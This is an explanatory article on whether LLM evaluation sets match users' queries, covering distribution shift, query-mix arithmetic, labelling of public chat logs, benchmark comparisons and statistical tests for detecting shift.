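# Do evaluation sets match what users ask? Distribution shift in deployed language models, and how it compares with training data quality

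## Queries, evaluation sets and training data

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Its developer trains it on a large amount of text, tests it, and releases it to users, who can type whatever they like. Because testing comes before release, the developer has to choose the test prompts. Those prompts and a method for scoring the answers make up an evaluation set. A user query is a prompt that a user sends to the model after its release.

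An evaluation set may not resemble the queries users send. For example, a developer may test a model mostly on programming problems, because a computer can check the answers, and then find that half the users want help with a letter. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. The "distribution" is how often each possible input turns up. A difference in the shares of coding, factual questions, writing and so on is called a difference in the query mix.

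### Three populations and three gaps

The prompts in the training data form a third population, alongside evaluation prompts and user queries. Any two of the three can differ, and the consequences depend on which two.

If training prompts differ from what users now ask, the model may perform worse than one with better-matched training. If evaluation prompts differ from user queries, the model's quality is unaffected, but the developer misjudges it. The further evaluation prompts are from the training data, the more the score reflects performance on unfamiliar requests, which may or may not be what users ask.

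In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared the prompts they had used to train models with prompts from later or different users. They also drew their evaluation prompts from these users, so their evaluation matched the simulated use by design. Their results are therefore evidence about how much performance a model loses when its training data come from other people, but not about whether an existing evaluation set is misleading.

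### When a held-out score predicts performance in use

Machine learning practitioners usually hold some examples back from training and score the model on those. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) restates the condition for this to work, which is that the held-out examples and the examples met in deployment must be independent draws from the same distribution. The average held-out score is then an unbiased estimate of the average score in deployment.

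Let s(x) be the model's score on prompt x. Averaging s over n evaluation prompts estimates the mean of s over the population that supplied those prompts. Users experience the mean of s over a different population, their own queries. A larger evaluation set reduces sampling noise but not the difference between these two means, which does not depend on n. For an error rate near 1% measured on 10,000 examples, *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way, and a million examples would reduce that to 0.02. The margin accounts only for sampling noise, not for the mismatch between the evaluation prompts and users' queries. A mismatched evaluation may still give a score close to the mean over users' queries if its differences happen to cancel, but the developer cannot tell that from the score.

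Thomas and colleagues argue that language models routinely fail to meet the condition, because developers train them on past text and users write to them later.

### The handwriting competition of 1992

An early and unusually well-documented case comes from handwriting recognition. The US Census Bureau wanted machines to read its forms, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a competition to test how well they could. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the competition. Twenty-nine groups received a disc of handwritten characters for training and later a second disc for the test, and twenty-six sent back results. Many competitors had error rates below 1% on examples they held back from the training disc. They did much worse on the test disc and were distressed about it, according to *Learning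 Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues).

The two discs held the writing of different people. The training characters came from 2,100 Census field workers who had filled in a form and returned it to their employer. The test characters came from 500 high-school students who had filled in the form during class. After the competition NIST trained one type of classifier on each group in turn and tested it on both, always on writers absent from its training data. For digits the error rates were:

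| Trained on | Tested on Census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on Census workers' digits had an error rate of 1.7% on other digits from Census workers and four times that rate on students' digits. The classifier trained on students' digits did about equally well on both groups, but it made twice as many errors on Census workers' digits as the classifier trained on them. The groups differed partly because students crossed their sevens in the European way far more often than Census workers did. When Kodak's team added crossed sevens to the training digits, its system's error rate on the test fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

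The difference in writers may not explain the whole gap, although later retellings present this explanation with more certainty. NIST had used an older program to cut the Census forms into single digits, and that program often failed where digits touched. It recovered 53,449 of a possible 65,000 digits on 500 forms, against 58,646 for the newer program that NIST used on the students' forms. The older program may therefore have left the hardest digits off the Census disc. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the explanation by writers "has not been proven". Whatever the cause, the test inputs differed from the training inputs, and competitors could not detect this from their scores on held-back training examples.

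LeCun and colleagues responded by mixing the two groups. They put half the students' digits into a new training set and half into a new test set, filled both with Census digits, and kept each writer's digits in only one set. The result, MNIST, was a standard benchmark for decades. It closed the gap between training and evaluation but not the gap between evaluation and use, because a half-and-half blend of students and Census staff does not correspond to any particular job.

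For *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) assembled American ZIP codes from the same NIST handwriting that MNIST draws on. In her ZIP codes, 0, 3, 4 and 5 turn up most often, whereas the most frequent digits among MNIST's test images are 1, 2, 7 and 9. One standard classifier misread 2.1% of single MNIST digits, which would imply at least one mistake in about 9.9% of five-digit codes, but the actual figure was 7.0%. The shift therefore reduced the classifier's errors in this case. Wagstaff attributes this at least partly to the different digit frequencies. The difference in writers probably helped too. Students wrote half the MNIST test digits but make up only about one in seven of the writers she drew from, and Yadav and Bottou found the Census half of the test set comparatively clean.

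### Covariate shift and concept shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A garden centre's helpline gets questions about seedlings in spring and about pruning in autumn, but the right way to prune a rose is the same all year. In concept shift, what counts as a good answer to the same question changes. If a library cuts its Saturday hours, last month's correct answer about when it closes is now wrong. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, and concept shift, which they call outcome shift, as a change in p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given an input.

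Covariate shift and concept shift need different repairs. Under covariate shift, the developer can keep the old reference answers but needs different prompts, or different weights on the existing ones. Under concept shift, the reference answers are out of date, even if the evaluation prompts match users' queries word for word. A statistical comparison of the two sets of prompts will not reveal this, since the prompts have not changed. Seegmiller and Preum treat the drift they study as covariate shift, which is reasonable for a comparison of prompts but does not capture changes in what users want from an answer.

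Covariate shift has a milder and a harsher form. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024), a study of image classifiers, separates shifts that only change how often familiar inputs occur from shifts that introduce something new. If photographs of cats go from mostly indoors to mostly outdoors, the old set already contains examples of both. If all the old photographs were taken by day and the new ones are taken at night, re-weighting the old set cannot produce a night-time example.

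### What a different query mix does to a score

Suppose the model stays fixed and every prompt belongs to one kind, such as coding or writing. An overall score is then the sum, over the kinds, of each kind's share times the model's average score on it. Subtracting one such sum from the other gives an identity:

score in use − evaluation score = sum over kinds of [(share in use × score in use) − (share in evaluation × score in evaluation)]

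An invented example shows it at work. The model scores 90 on coding, 80 on factual questions and 60 on writing.

| Kind of query | Share in evaluation | Share in use | Score in evaluation | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 20% | 90 | 90 |
| Factual questions | 40% | 30% | 80 | 80 |
| Writing | 10% | 50% | 60 | 50 |

The overall score is 45 + 32 + 6 = 83 with the evaluation mix. It falls to 18 + 24 + 30 = 72 if users bring the second mix and their prompts are no harder than the evaluation prompts. In the last column, users' writing requests are also harder than those in the evaluation set. The model scores only 50 on them, which lowers the overall score to 18 + 24 + 25 = 67.

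Of the total fall of 16 points, 11 come from the change in mix and 5 from harder writing prompts. This split comes from changing the mix first and the scores second, as Singh and colleagues do in their general version of the calculation. If writing gets harder first, while it is still a tenth of the prompts, the score drops by 1 point, to 82, and the change in mix then lowers it by another 15. The two splits differ by 4 points because harder writing prompts lower the score more when writing is a larger share of the prompts (40 extra percentage points of share times 10 lost points of score). Neither order is the true one, so anyone reporting such a split should say which they used. Taking the mix first is practical because a developer who knows the users' mix can calculate the 11 points from existing scores, whereas the 5 points require someone to collect real writing requests and score the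 answers.

The separate terms of the sum are a poor guide to which category caused the drop. In the example, they are −27 for coding, −8 for factual questions and +19 for writing. Writing has the only positive term because it makes up so much more of the prompts than before, even though the model is weakest at writing and the writing prompts got harder.

The result also depends a good deal on how finely queries are divided into kinds. If the harder writing requests are harder because more of them are long, splitting writing into short and long pieces would attribute some of the 5 points to the mix instead. If users have come to want something different from the same writing prompt (concept shift), that loss is also included in the 5 points. The chosen kinds don't explain those points, which is a reason to read some of the prompts. The identity also needs a score for each kind in both columns,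 and a kind of query that never occurs in the evaluation set has no score there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles the corresponding problem in its own decomposition by comparing performance on a distribution that the two populations share, and accounting separately for the move from each population to that shared distribution.

A different mix of inputs can also change which of two models is better. Wagstaff's best network misread 3% of ZIP codes across the United States, while an older type of classifier misread 7%. But on codes from Colorado and Wyoming, the network's error rate was 5 percentage points higher than the older classifier's.

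### Instruction tuning and the quality of training data

Developers first pretrain a language model to continue passages from a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, they then train it on prompts paired with good responses so that it follows requests. The prompts may come from hired writers or from earlier users. Seegmiller and Preum took prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in return for free access, and trained smaller models on those prompts and the OpenAI models' responses. Tuning sets can be small, and Seegmiller and Preum sampled only 5,000 training prompts per place to compare cities and states. Instruction tuning is therefore a natural stage to address a mismatch with what users ask, since a team can choose and check 5,000 examples but could never do the same for the pretraining text.

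Training data quality means how correct, clear, varied and free of duplicates the training examples are, as measured by a stated check. In an earlier collection of postal digits, LeCun and colleagues found that automatic cutting had mangled some characters so badly that a piece of a 7 looked like a mislabelled 1. Removing the worst of these from the training set improved their classifiers. They kept the mangled characters in the test set, where they made up about 2% of the examples, so that the measurement would be fair.

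The check used to judge data quality affects whether quality can be compared with shift. Seegmiller and Preum, following other researchers, judge training data by the performance of the resulting model. By that definition, data from the right users count as better data simply because of their source, so the claim that quality matters more than shift becomes hard to test. Variety raises a similar difficulty. The Census workers' digits were clean and people had checked them, but they contained few crossed sevens, and recognising this as a fault required knowing something about the students. There is evidence in favour of careful selection. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that a pretrained image model tuned on 64 examples, chosen to remove a bias, performed better under a shift than one tuned on an entire large collection of faces, though someone first had to work out which bias to remove.

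The handwriting episode led Wilkinson and colleagues to advise buyers to test any system on data from their own application, and LeCun and colleagues to advise builders to tune a system to the kind of data it will probably receive. Both take money and staff time, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide when detecting shift is more useful than working on training data.

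## Comparing evaluation prompts with what users ask

A developer can check an evaluation set against user queries simply by taking a random sample of the queries, labeling it and the evaluation prompts in the same way, and comparing how common each label is in the two sets. This shows where the sets differ, which a single figure from a statistical test does not.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should cover the whole period and all the users the developer cares about. It also matters whether the sample is drawn from conversations or single messages, because the two can give different results. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent, a model that can edit a project's files and run commands. Half of the sessions contained only one message from the user, but these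 supplied only about a sixth of the roughly 14,000 messages. A random sample of messages would therefore consist mostly of excerpts from longer exchanges.

Private details have to be removed before anyone reads the sample. The quick way is to delete every conversation that contains them, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to do for the million conversations they released in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. But people give personal details mainly in certain kinds of request, such as letters, CVs and questions about their health, so deleting whole conversations probably leaves too few of those requests in the sample. Replacing each name or number with a placeholder keeps the request.

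Near-duplicates need more thought. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of their prompts into 20 topics, two contained many prompts that followed one template, and they suspect that scripts had submitted these in bulk. A developer would want to count such a batch once. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded queries whose similarity to another was above 0.9, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They also kept only the last conversation from each device.

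These filters suit a test set that should contain varied tasks, but they remove too much when the goal is to measure how common each task is. If a thousand customers ask how to reset a password, password resets are a large part of what the model is used for. It is safer to remove repeats from the same account and keep similar questions from different people.

### Labelling both sets

Six labels cover most of the differences that matter:

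| Label | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task | The main thing the user wants done, chosen from a fixed list |
| Length | Words or tokens in the message, with pasted text and earlier messages counted separately |
| Language | The language or languages of the message |
| Turns | How many messages the user sends in the conversation |
| Clarity | Whether an expert could do the task from the prompt without asking for more |
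| False premise | Whether the request takes something untrue for granted |

The clarity label follows *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025), which calls a request underspecified if an expert would need more information to fulfil it. A user who asks why Parliament repealed a law that is still in force has sent a prompt with a false premise. People who write test questions are unlikely to write such prompts by accident, since they usually know the answer beforehand.

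The same labeller should label both sets using the same definitions, preferably without knowing which set a prompt came from. Slinko and colleagues used one language model, with the same instructions, to assign each message and each benchmark prompt to one of 16 types of request. They revised the definitions after reading samples of the results. Three different models agreed on 76.1% of the labels, but the study had no human labels to measure accuracy against. A difference of a few percentage points between two shares could therefore come from the labelling.

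Choosing task names from a fixed list avoids having to merge them later. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead let GPT-4 name tasks freely, then had to merge the 13,783 names it produced for 94,145 pieces of conversation. The names were good; three graduate students checked 100 of them and found none that was simply wrong.

Models do less well on labels that need more judgement. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted users' follow-up messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. Two people agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Labels for clarity and false premises probably need similar judgement, so a person should assign them or at least check a sample.

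### Comparing the shares

Slinko and colleagues compared the engineers' messages with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from bug reports and feature requests. Each benchmark task reaches the agent as one message.

| Kind of request | SWE-Bench Pro | Engineers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

To match the engineers' mix, 49 of every 100 benchmark tasks would have to be of a different kind. The benchmark's share of new features is 35.8 percentage points higher than in the engineers' messages, and its share of bug fixes is 13.2 points higher, which adds up to 49 points. "Everything else" includes planning, code review, running commands and questions. In sessions with at least three user messages, 6.1% of messages were questions about how the project's own code worked and another 9.7% were general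 programming questions.

If someone labels every prompt in the benchmark, its shares have no sampling error, but the users' shares do because they come from a sample of queries. With 400 randomly drawn queries, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to establish the differences in the table, but too small to distinguish 6% from 8%.

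Slinko and colleagues also combine comparisons of session lengths, request types, and how often one type follows another into a single score. For each comparison, they take one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The score is the geometric mean of the three results, multiplied by 100. When they split each benchmark task into several messages, the result scored 59.6 against the engineers' longer sessions. Adding questions about the project's code raised the score to 77.8. Dividing request types more finely can lower the score for the same two sets but never raise it, so scores are comparable only if they use the same labels.

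### What public logs can stand in for

A developer who has no users yet can borrow someone else's logs. What they are good for depends on why people were typing.

Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to real needs than the other large public log, with longer exchanges and more complex instructions. WildChat is a reasonable stand-in for everyday requests to a general assistant, but probably a poor one for confidential work or for businesses that pay for a service, because its users had to share their conversations in return for free access, and those terms would have put such users off. Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to study how prompts vary with date and place. Because of this variation, a developer still has to choose which part of it to use.

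Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 from a free website for comparing models. Visitors did not have to register, and Zheng and colleagues kept them interested by publishing rankings of the models. One of the site's three interfaces was an ordinary chat with a single model, and the site's default model accounts for nearly half of the conversations. Liu and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they infer from the kind of site it was that the log is a record of people testing models, with shorter prompts and more edge cases.

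The log is useful for studying short prompts, prompts in its 154 languages, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It is weaker evidence of how common each task is. Most of its English prompts concerned coding and software, and Zheng and colleagues warn that its topics may not reflect use elsewhere.

Prompts from the two logs scored almost the same on average when Liu and colleagues rated 1,000 random prompts from each for seven qualities, including specificity and complexity. The averages were 0.311 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.314 for WildChat. They differed clearly only for prompts whose answers drew a reaction. For prompts followed by negative feedback, for example, the average was 0.231 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.317 in WildChat.

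Logs can differ just as much within a single field. Slinko and colleagues labelled three public collections of coding-agent sessions, and all three differed visibly from the JetBrains sessions and from one another. A company that makes a coding tool therefore can't assume that another tool's logs represent its own users.

Some teams have a language model write test prompts instead. A practitioners' guide, hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), advises against relying on such prompts for specialised documents, languages with little available text, fields such as medicine and law, and groups of users whom models represent badly. The guide gives no measurements, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague software reports written by people contained more code snippets, error messages, links and unfinished sentences than vague reports written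 by GPT-4o.

### What comparisons have found since 2023

Ouyang and colleagues compared 2,911 English datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, with conversations that people chose to share through a browser extension called ShareGPT. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the datasets. Of the users' requests, 21.3% were for help with writing and 19.9% for help with code. About another 23% were for advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis or evaluation, which researchers had seldom studied in that form.

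The comparison counts every dataset once, regardless of how many teams tested on it, so it reflects what researchers had built better than what developers were measuring. The user data may also overrepresent striking conversations, because people choose which ones to upload.

Newer benchmarks consist of open-ended requests, and some take them directly from users. Lin and colleagues compared four of these:

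| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the prompts | Average query length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | Written by hand | 202 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Several existing datasets | 165 |
| ArenaHard | 500 | Users of a model-comparison site | 406 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Users in WildChat | 979 |

A benchmark built from real user queries can still have an unrealistic mix of tasks. Every prompt in ArenaHard came from a user, but more than 57% of them involve coding and debugging. AlpacaEval has the opposite bias. Over half of its prompts are requests for information and only 6% are about coding, while more than 20 individual prompts are requests for recipes. For WildBench, Lin and colleagues sampled prompts to keep the mix of tasks close to WildChat's.

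WildBench resembles WildChat in its tasks but is harder by design. Lin and colleagues removed non-English and toxic conversations, queries shorter than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 3,000, and conversations with more than five turns. They then had three language models rate the difficulty of the remaining tasks and dropped any that all three rated easy.

The best-known contrast between these benchmarks is prompt length. Liu and colleagues report an average of about 92 tokens per prompt for MT-Bench and about 499 for WildBench. Which length is realistic depends on the product. Prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M average only about 70 tokens, and MT-Bench was meant to cover common questions from the site where those prompts were collected. WildBench's prompts are longer partly because a different group of people wrote them and partly because its filters removed short and easy ones.

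The choice between MT-Bench and WildBench can reverse a decision about whether to adopt a training method. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained about an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a better one, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers, using conversations from each of the two logs, which made four comparisons. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth, but lowered the WildBench score in all four.

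The shares from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M reflect what people asked chatbots in 2023, when models could do far less. They are useful as examples of how to make the comparison, but they are too old to serve as targets for a developer in 2026. The JetBrains sessions are much more recent but cover only one kind of product.

### Coding requests with missing details

Matching the mix of tasks still leaves differences in how people put their requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested what happens when a coding request lacks detail. They began with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software reports that reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by cutting code snippets and error messages. Each coding agent then worked under three conditions:

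- with the full report;
- with the short version and nobody to ask;
- with the short version and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full report and answered questions from it.

All six models solved the fewest problems with the short version alone, more with the simulated user, and the most with the full report. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the researchers had to instruct the agents to ask questions. When the instructions allowed questions but didn't require them, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none in 44% of the cases with missing details, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

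The experiment establishes that a score on complete reports is a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones, but these losses do not estimate what real users would experience. The shortened reports left out more detail than people's vague reports usually do. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which many real users would not, and was probably more cooperative than a person.

Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into successive messages that together contained every original requirement, and ran four models on both versions. The split version cost about twice as much to run, but the share of tasks solved did not consistently rise or fall. They ran each version three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect.

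The two results suggest that agents fail more because of details they never receive than because of details that arrive late. This is tentative, since the studies used different benchmarks and different models. If it holds, a developer who finds that users' prompts are less clear than the evaluation prompts should address that before the number of turns. The number of turns still matters for predicting costs.

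### Medical messages in different words

Patients describe the same symptoms in very different ways. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences affect a model's advice. Five models read descriptions of patients and made three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original description.

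GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual clinicians (90.5%). When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial tone, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by about 16. MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, had the lowest accuracy on the originals but lost at most 3.6 points under any rewriting. An evaluation that used only the original descriptions would not have shown this difference between the models.

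Rewriting a description may change the right advice, since a patient who sounds more distressed may need more care. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, averaged over changes in tone and in the patient's stated gender. The clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but selecting cases where their majority advice stayed the same makes that result more likely.

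The check weakens the objection but does not remove it, because two descriptions can lead to the same yes-or-no advice and still differ medically. A model also wrote the rewrites, so they may not resemble how anxious patients write. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may not show losses of the same size.

### Conversations with people

In the medical experiment, the model received one complete message and gave one answer. Users often leave something out, ask again, or reject what the model tells them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured the effect of these behaviours by holding the questions fixed. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and paid people to answer them with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned a small bonus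 for each correct answer.

MMLU is usually scored by giving the model the full question and requiring a single-letter reply. Scores obtained this way mispredicted the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely reduced the average error to 10 points, so about half of the original error came from the test format, which a developer can correct without recruiting anyone.

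When the models gave free-text answers without users, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried the question themselves. Participants often gave the model less information than the full question contained, which hurt GPT-4o in mathematics. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, which narrowed the gap because Llama made more of them. A developer who used the 25-point gap to decide whether GPT-4o was worth its price would have overestimated the benefit to these users.

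Participants also wrote their own messages, so this experiment combines the effects of wording and interaction. A developer can test wording by rewriting the evaluation prompts and running the model again. Testing interaction requires people, or a simulated user that someone has checked against people, because an unchecked one may be more patient and better informed than the people it replaces. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their data, the correlation between its results and real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 0.2.

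### When an evaluation set should not match user queries

Many evaluation sets contain a much higher share of difficult or dangerous prompts than users send, often for good reason. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. A developer who wants to know how the model handles such requests has to collect them deliberately.

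Scores on prompts chosen to expose failures help to compare models and find weaknesses, but they do not measure how often models fail in use. Zheng and colleagues selected 50 conversations in which users had tried to get round a model's safeguards, and sent them to several models. An automatic filter flagged GPT-4's response in 34% of cases, against 18% for Claude 2 and 66% for Vicuna-13B. By comparison, 109 of the 7,304 GPT-4 conversations in the log contained a flagged response, or about 1.5%. Both GPT-4 figures are rough because the filter misses some harmful text.

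Hard prompts also help to rank strong models, because a prompt that every model answers well doesn't show which is better. Lin and colleagues compared WildBench scores with ratings from human votes on difficult prompts at the model-comparison site. For the top models, the correlation was 0.95 or 0.98, depending on the scoring method. ArenaHard reached 0.91 despite its many coding prompts, so an unbalanced mix can still rank models roughly correctly. But the ratings came from visitors to one site, and rankings can change when the mix changes, as they did for the two digit classifiers on ZIP codes from Colorado and Wyoming.

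What the developer wants to know therefore determines which prompts to use:

| Purpose | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often users get a good answer | A random sample of user queries |
| Decide whether a new model would serve current users better | A random sample of user queries |
| Notice when an update harms common tasks | A random sample, with enough prompts for each common task |
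| Rank strong models | Hard prompts, preferably of the kinds users send |
| Look for rare or dangerous failures | Prompts chosen because they are risky |
| Measure quality for a small group of users | Extra prompts drawn at random from that group |

A developer can include extra prompts from one category and still estimate the overall score for users by weighting each category's score by its share of user queries. Suppose 2% of queries are medical, and the evaluation set contains 500 medical prompts and 500 others. If the model scores 70 on the medical prompts and 90 on the others, the plain average is 80, but the weighted average is 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.6.

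This works only if the 500 medical prompts are a random sample of users' medical queries. If someone picked them because they were difficult, the score of 70 is too low and no choice of weights will correct it. WildBench has this limitation because its tasks occur in about the same proportions as in WildChat, but the easy requests are missing, so its score can't be converted into an average for WildChat's users. A developer who wants to measure both performance on difficult prompts and average performance on users' requests should keep two sets and report a score for each.

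## Detecting a shift with statistical tests

Comparing label shares reveals only the differences that someone thought to label, and it cannot show whether a small difference is real or due to which queries were sampled. A two-sample test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both samples came from the same population. Some tests work on the text itself, so they can also detect differences that nobody labeled.

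### Setting up a test

Every test in this section follows the same procedure:

1. Fix a reference sample. This is the evaluation set if the developer wants to know whether it matches current queries, or a sample of earlier queries if the developer wants to know whether users have changed.
2. Turn each prompt into something a computer can compare, such as a task label, a list of word sequences, an embedding, or the probability that a language model assigns to the text.
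3. Choose a statistic, a single number that summarises how far apart the two samples are.
4. Find the range of values that the statistic takes when there is no shift.
5. Set a threshold beyond which someone investigates.

The developer needs a no-shift range because two samples from the same population are never identical. To find it, the developer draws two random samples from one population, such as last month's queries, using the same sample sizes as in the real comparison. They then calculate the statistic and repeat the process many times. Seegmiller and Preum did this with 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat. The average MAUVE score was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.01, although identical sets would score 1. A score of 0.95 between an evaluation set and user queries, calculated in the same way, would therefore be no evidence of a shift, while 0.90 would be strong evidence.

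A permutation test pools the two samples being compared and repeatedly divides the prompts into two groups at random. The p-value is the share of these random groupings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the developer investigates whenever the p-value falls below 5%, about one test in 20 will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Because the test uses only the two samples, it is convenient for an evaluation set that is too small to split.

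Splitting by account is safer than splitting by prompt, which scatters each user's messages over both halves and makes the halves more alike than two groups of different people would be. The no-shift range is then too narrow, so ordinary differences between users look like a shift.

### Testing counts of labels

The simplest test uses the labels from the previous section. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed count O for each label in each set with the count E that would be expected if both sets had the same mix:

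X² = sum over labels and sets of (O − E)² / E

Suppose 40 of 400 evaluation prompts and 60 of 400 user queries ask for help with writing. If both sets had the same mix, we would expect 50 writing prompts and 350 others in each. X² is 100/50 + 100/50 + 100/350 + 100/350, or about 4.6. With two categories, X² exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time, so this difference of 5 percentage points is barely significant at the 5% level.

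The result is easy to interpret because the developer can see which labels contributed most to the sum. But the test misses any change within a label. If writing requests stay at 10% but shift from birthday messages to grant applications, X² does not change.

### Training a classifier to identify the source

A classifier two-sample test needs no list of labels. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the steps. The developer mixes equal numbers of prompts from the two sources, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict which source each prompt came from, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sources have the same distribution of prompts, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on n held-out prompts varies around 50% with a standard error of 1/(2√n).

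With 1,000 held-out prompts, half from each source, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is nearly four standard errors above chance and would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if there were no shift. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.16 points, so an accuracy of 50.5% is also significant and would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if there were no shift.

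The two results are very different in size, however. If a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, then 2a − 1 is the share of prompts in one set that would have to be replaced to make it match the other. This share is 12% for an accuracy of 56% and 1% for an accuracy of 50.5%. On a scale from 0 to 100, replacing 1% of the prompts can change an average score by at most 1 point. Replacing 12% could change it by anywhere from 0 to 12 points, depending on how the model does on the new prompts. A significant test result therefore shows that the two sets differ, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

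A real classifier is rarely the best possible one, so 2a − 1 is a lower bound on the difference, subject to sampling error. For scale, SWE-Bench Pro and the engineers' messages differ by 49% in the kinds of request they contain, so a classifier given only the kind of request could identify the source correctly 74.5% of the time.

The same arithmetic indicates how many prompts a test needs. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a shift that is really there. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 50% plus ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula:

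power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is a fraction (0.06 for an accuracy of 56%), and z is 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. It gives these chances of detection:

| Held-out prompts | True accuracy 52% | True accuracy 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A test on 1,000 held-out prompts would fail to detect a true accuracy of 52% about two times in three, so a finding of "no significant shift" may only mean that the sample was small.

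Prompts used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test it, so the method is a poor choice for small samples. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that using accuracy as the test statistic loses some power, because accuracy can only change in steps. A flexible classifier finds subtler patterns but needs more prompts for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

The classifier also uses any trace of where a prompt came from. If every evaluation prompt ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, accuracy will be close to 100% even if the questions themselves match what users ask. The developer has to clean both sets in the same way, then read the prompts that the classifier assigned most confidently to see which features distinguished them.

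### Measuring distances between embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. It takes the average similarity between pairs of prompts within the first set, adds the average within the second set, and subtracts twice the average between the sets:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The x's are embeddings from one set, the y's are from the other, and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between prompts. If the two sets come from the same population, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

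MMD² has no natural unit, so a developer cannot tell from a value of 0.01 whether the shift is large. Computation grows with the square of the sample size, so two sets of 1,000 prompts require about 2 million comparisons, and two sets of 100,000 require about 20 billion. The test's power also tends to fall as embeddings get longer, according to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting shifts in images.

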